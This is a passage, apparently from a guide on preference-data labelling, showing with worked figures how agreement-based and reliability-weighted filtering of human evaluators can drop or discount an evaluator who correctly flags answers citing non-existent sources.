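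Another common screen is disagreement with peers. Like overlap, it misses a group that drifts together, and like reliability weighting, it can count against the first person to notice a real problem. Suppose an evaluator called Mia agrees with the majority on 85% of comparisons. She then discovers that one kind of answer, present in 30% of pairs, cites sources that do not exist, and reverses her usual choice in those pairs. Her agreement with the majority falls to

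0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15% = 64%

A developer who removes everyone below 70% will remove Mia. If her colleagues notice the false citations one at a time, the same rule will remove each of them too, and the majority view will never change.

Softer methods can do the same damage less visibly. Suppose RE-PO's model gives the answer with false citations an 85% chance of winning, and Mia's reliability has dropped to 0.64. When she picks the other answer, the confidence in her label is 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.306) = 24%. Training then treats her label mainly as a vote for the answer with false citations.

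The pattern of disagreement helps distinguish Mia from a careless evaluator. She disagrees with the majority only when one answer has the false citations, while a careless evaluator disagrees on all kinds of pairs, including obvious ones. Before discarding anyone's labels, a developer should check whether the disagreements share a feature, ask the evaluator to explain a few of them, and have someone verify the explanation. This takes more time than just applying a cut-off, but it is only needed for the evaluators the cut-off flags.
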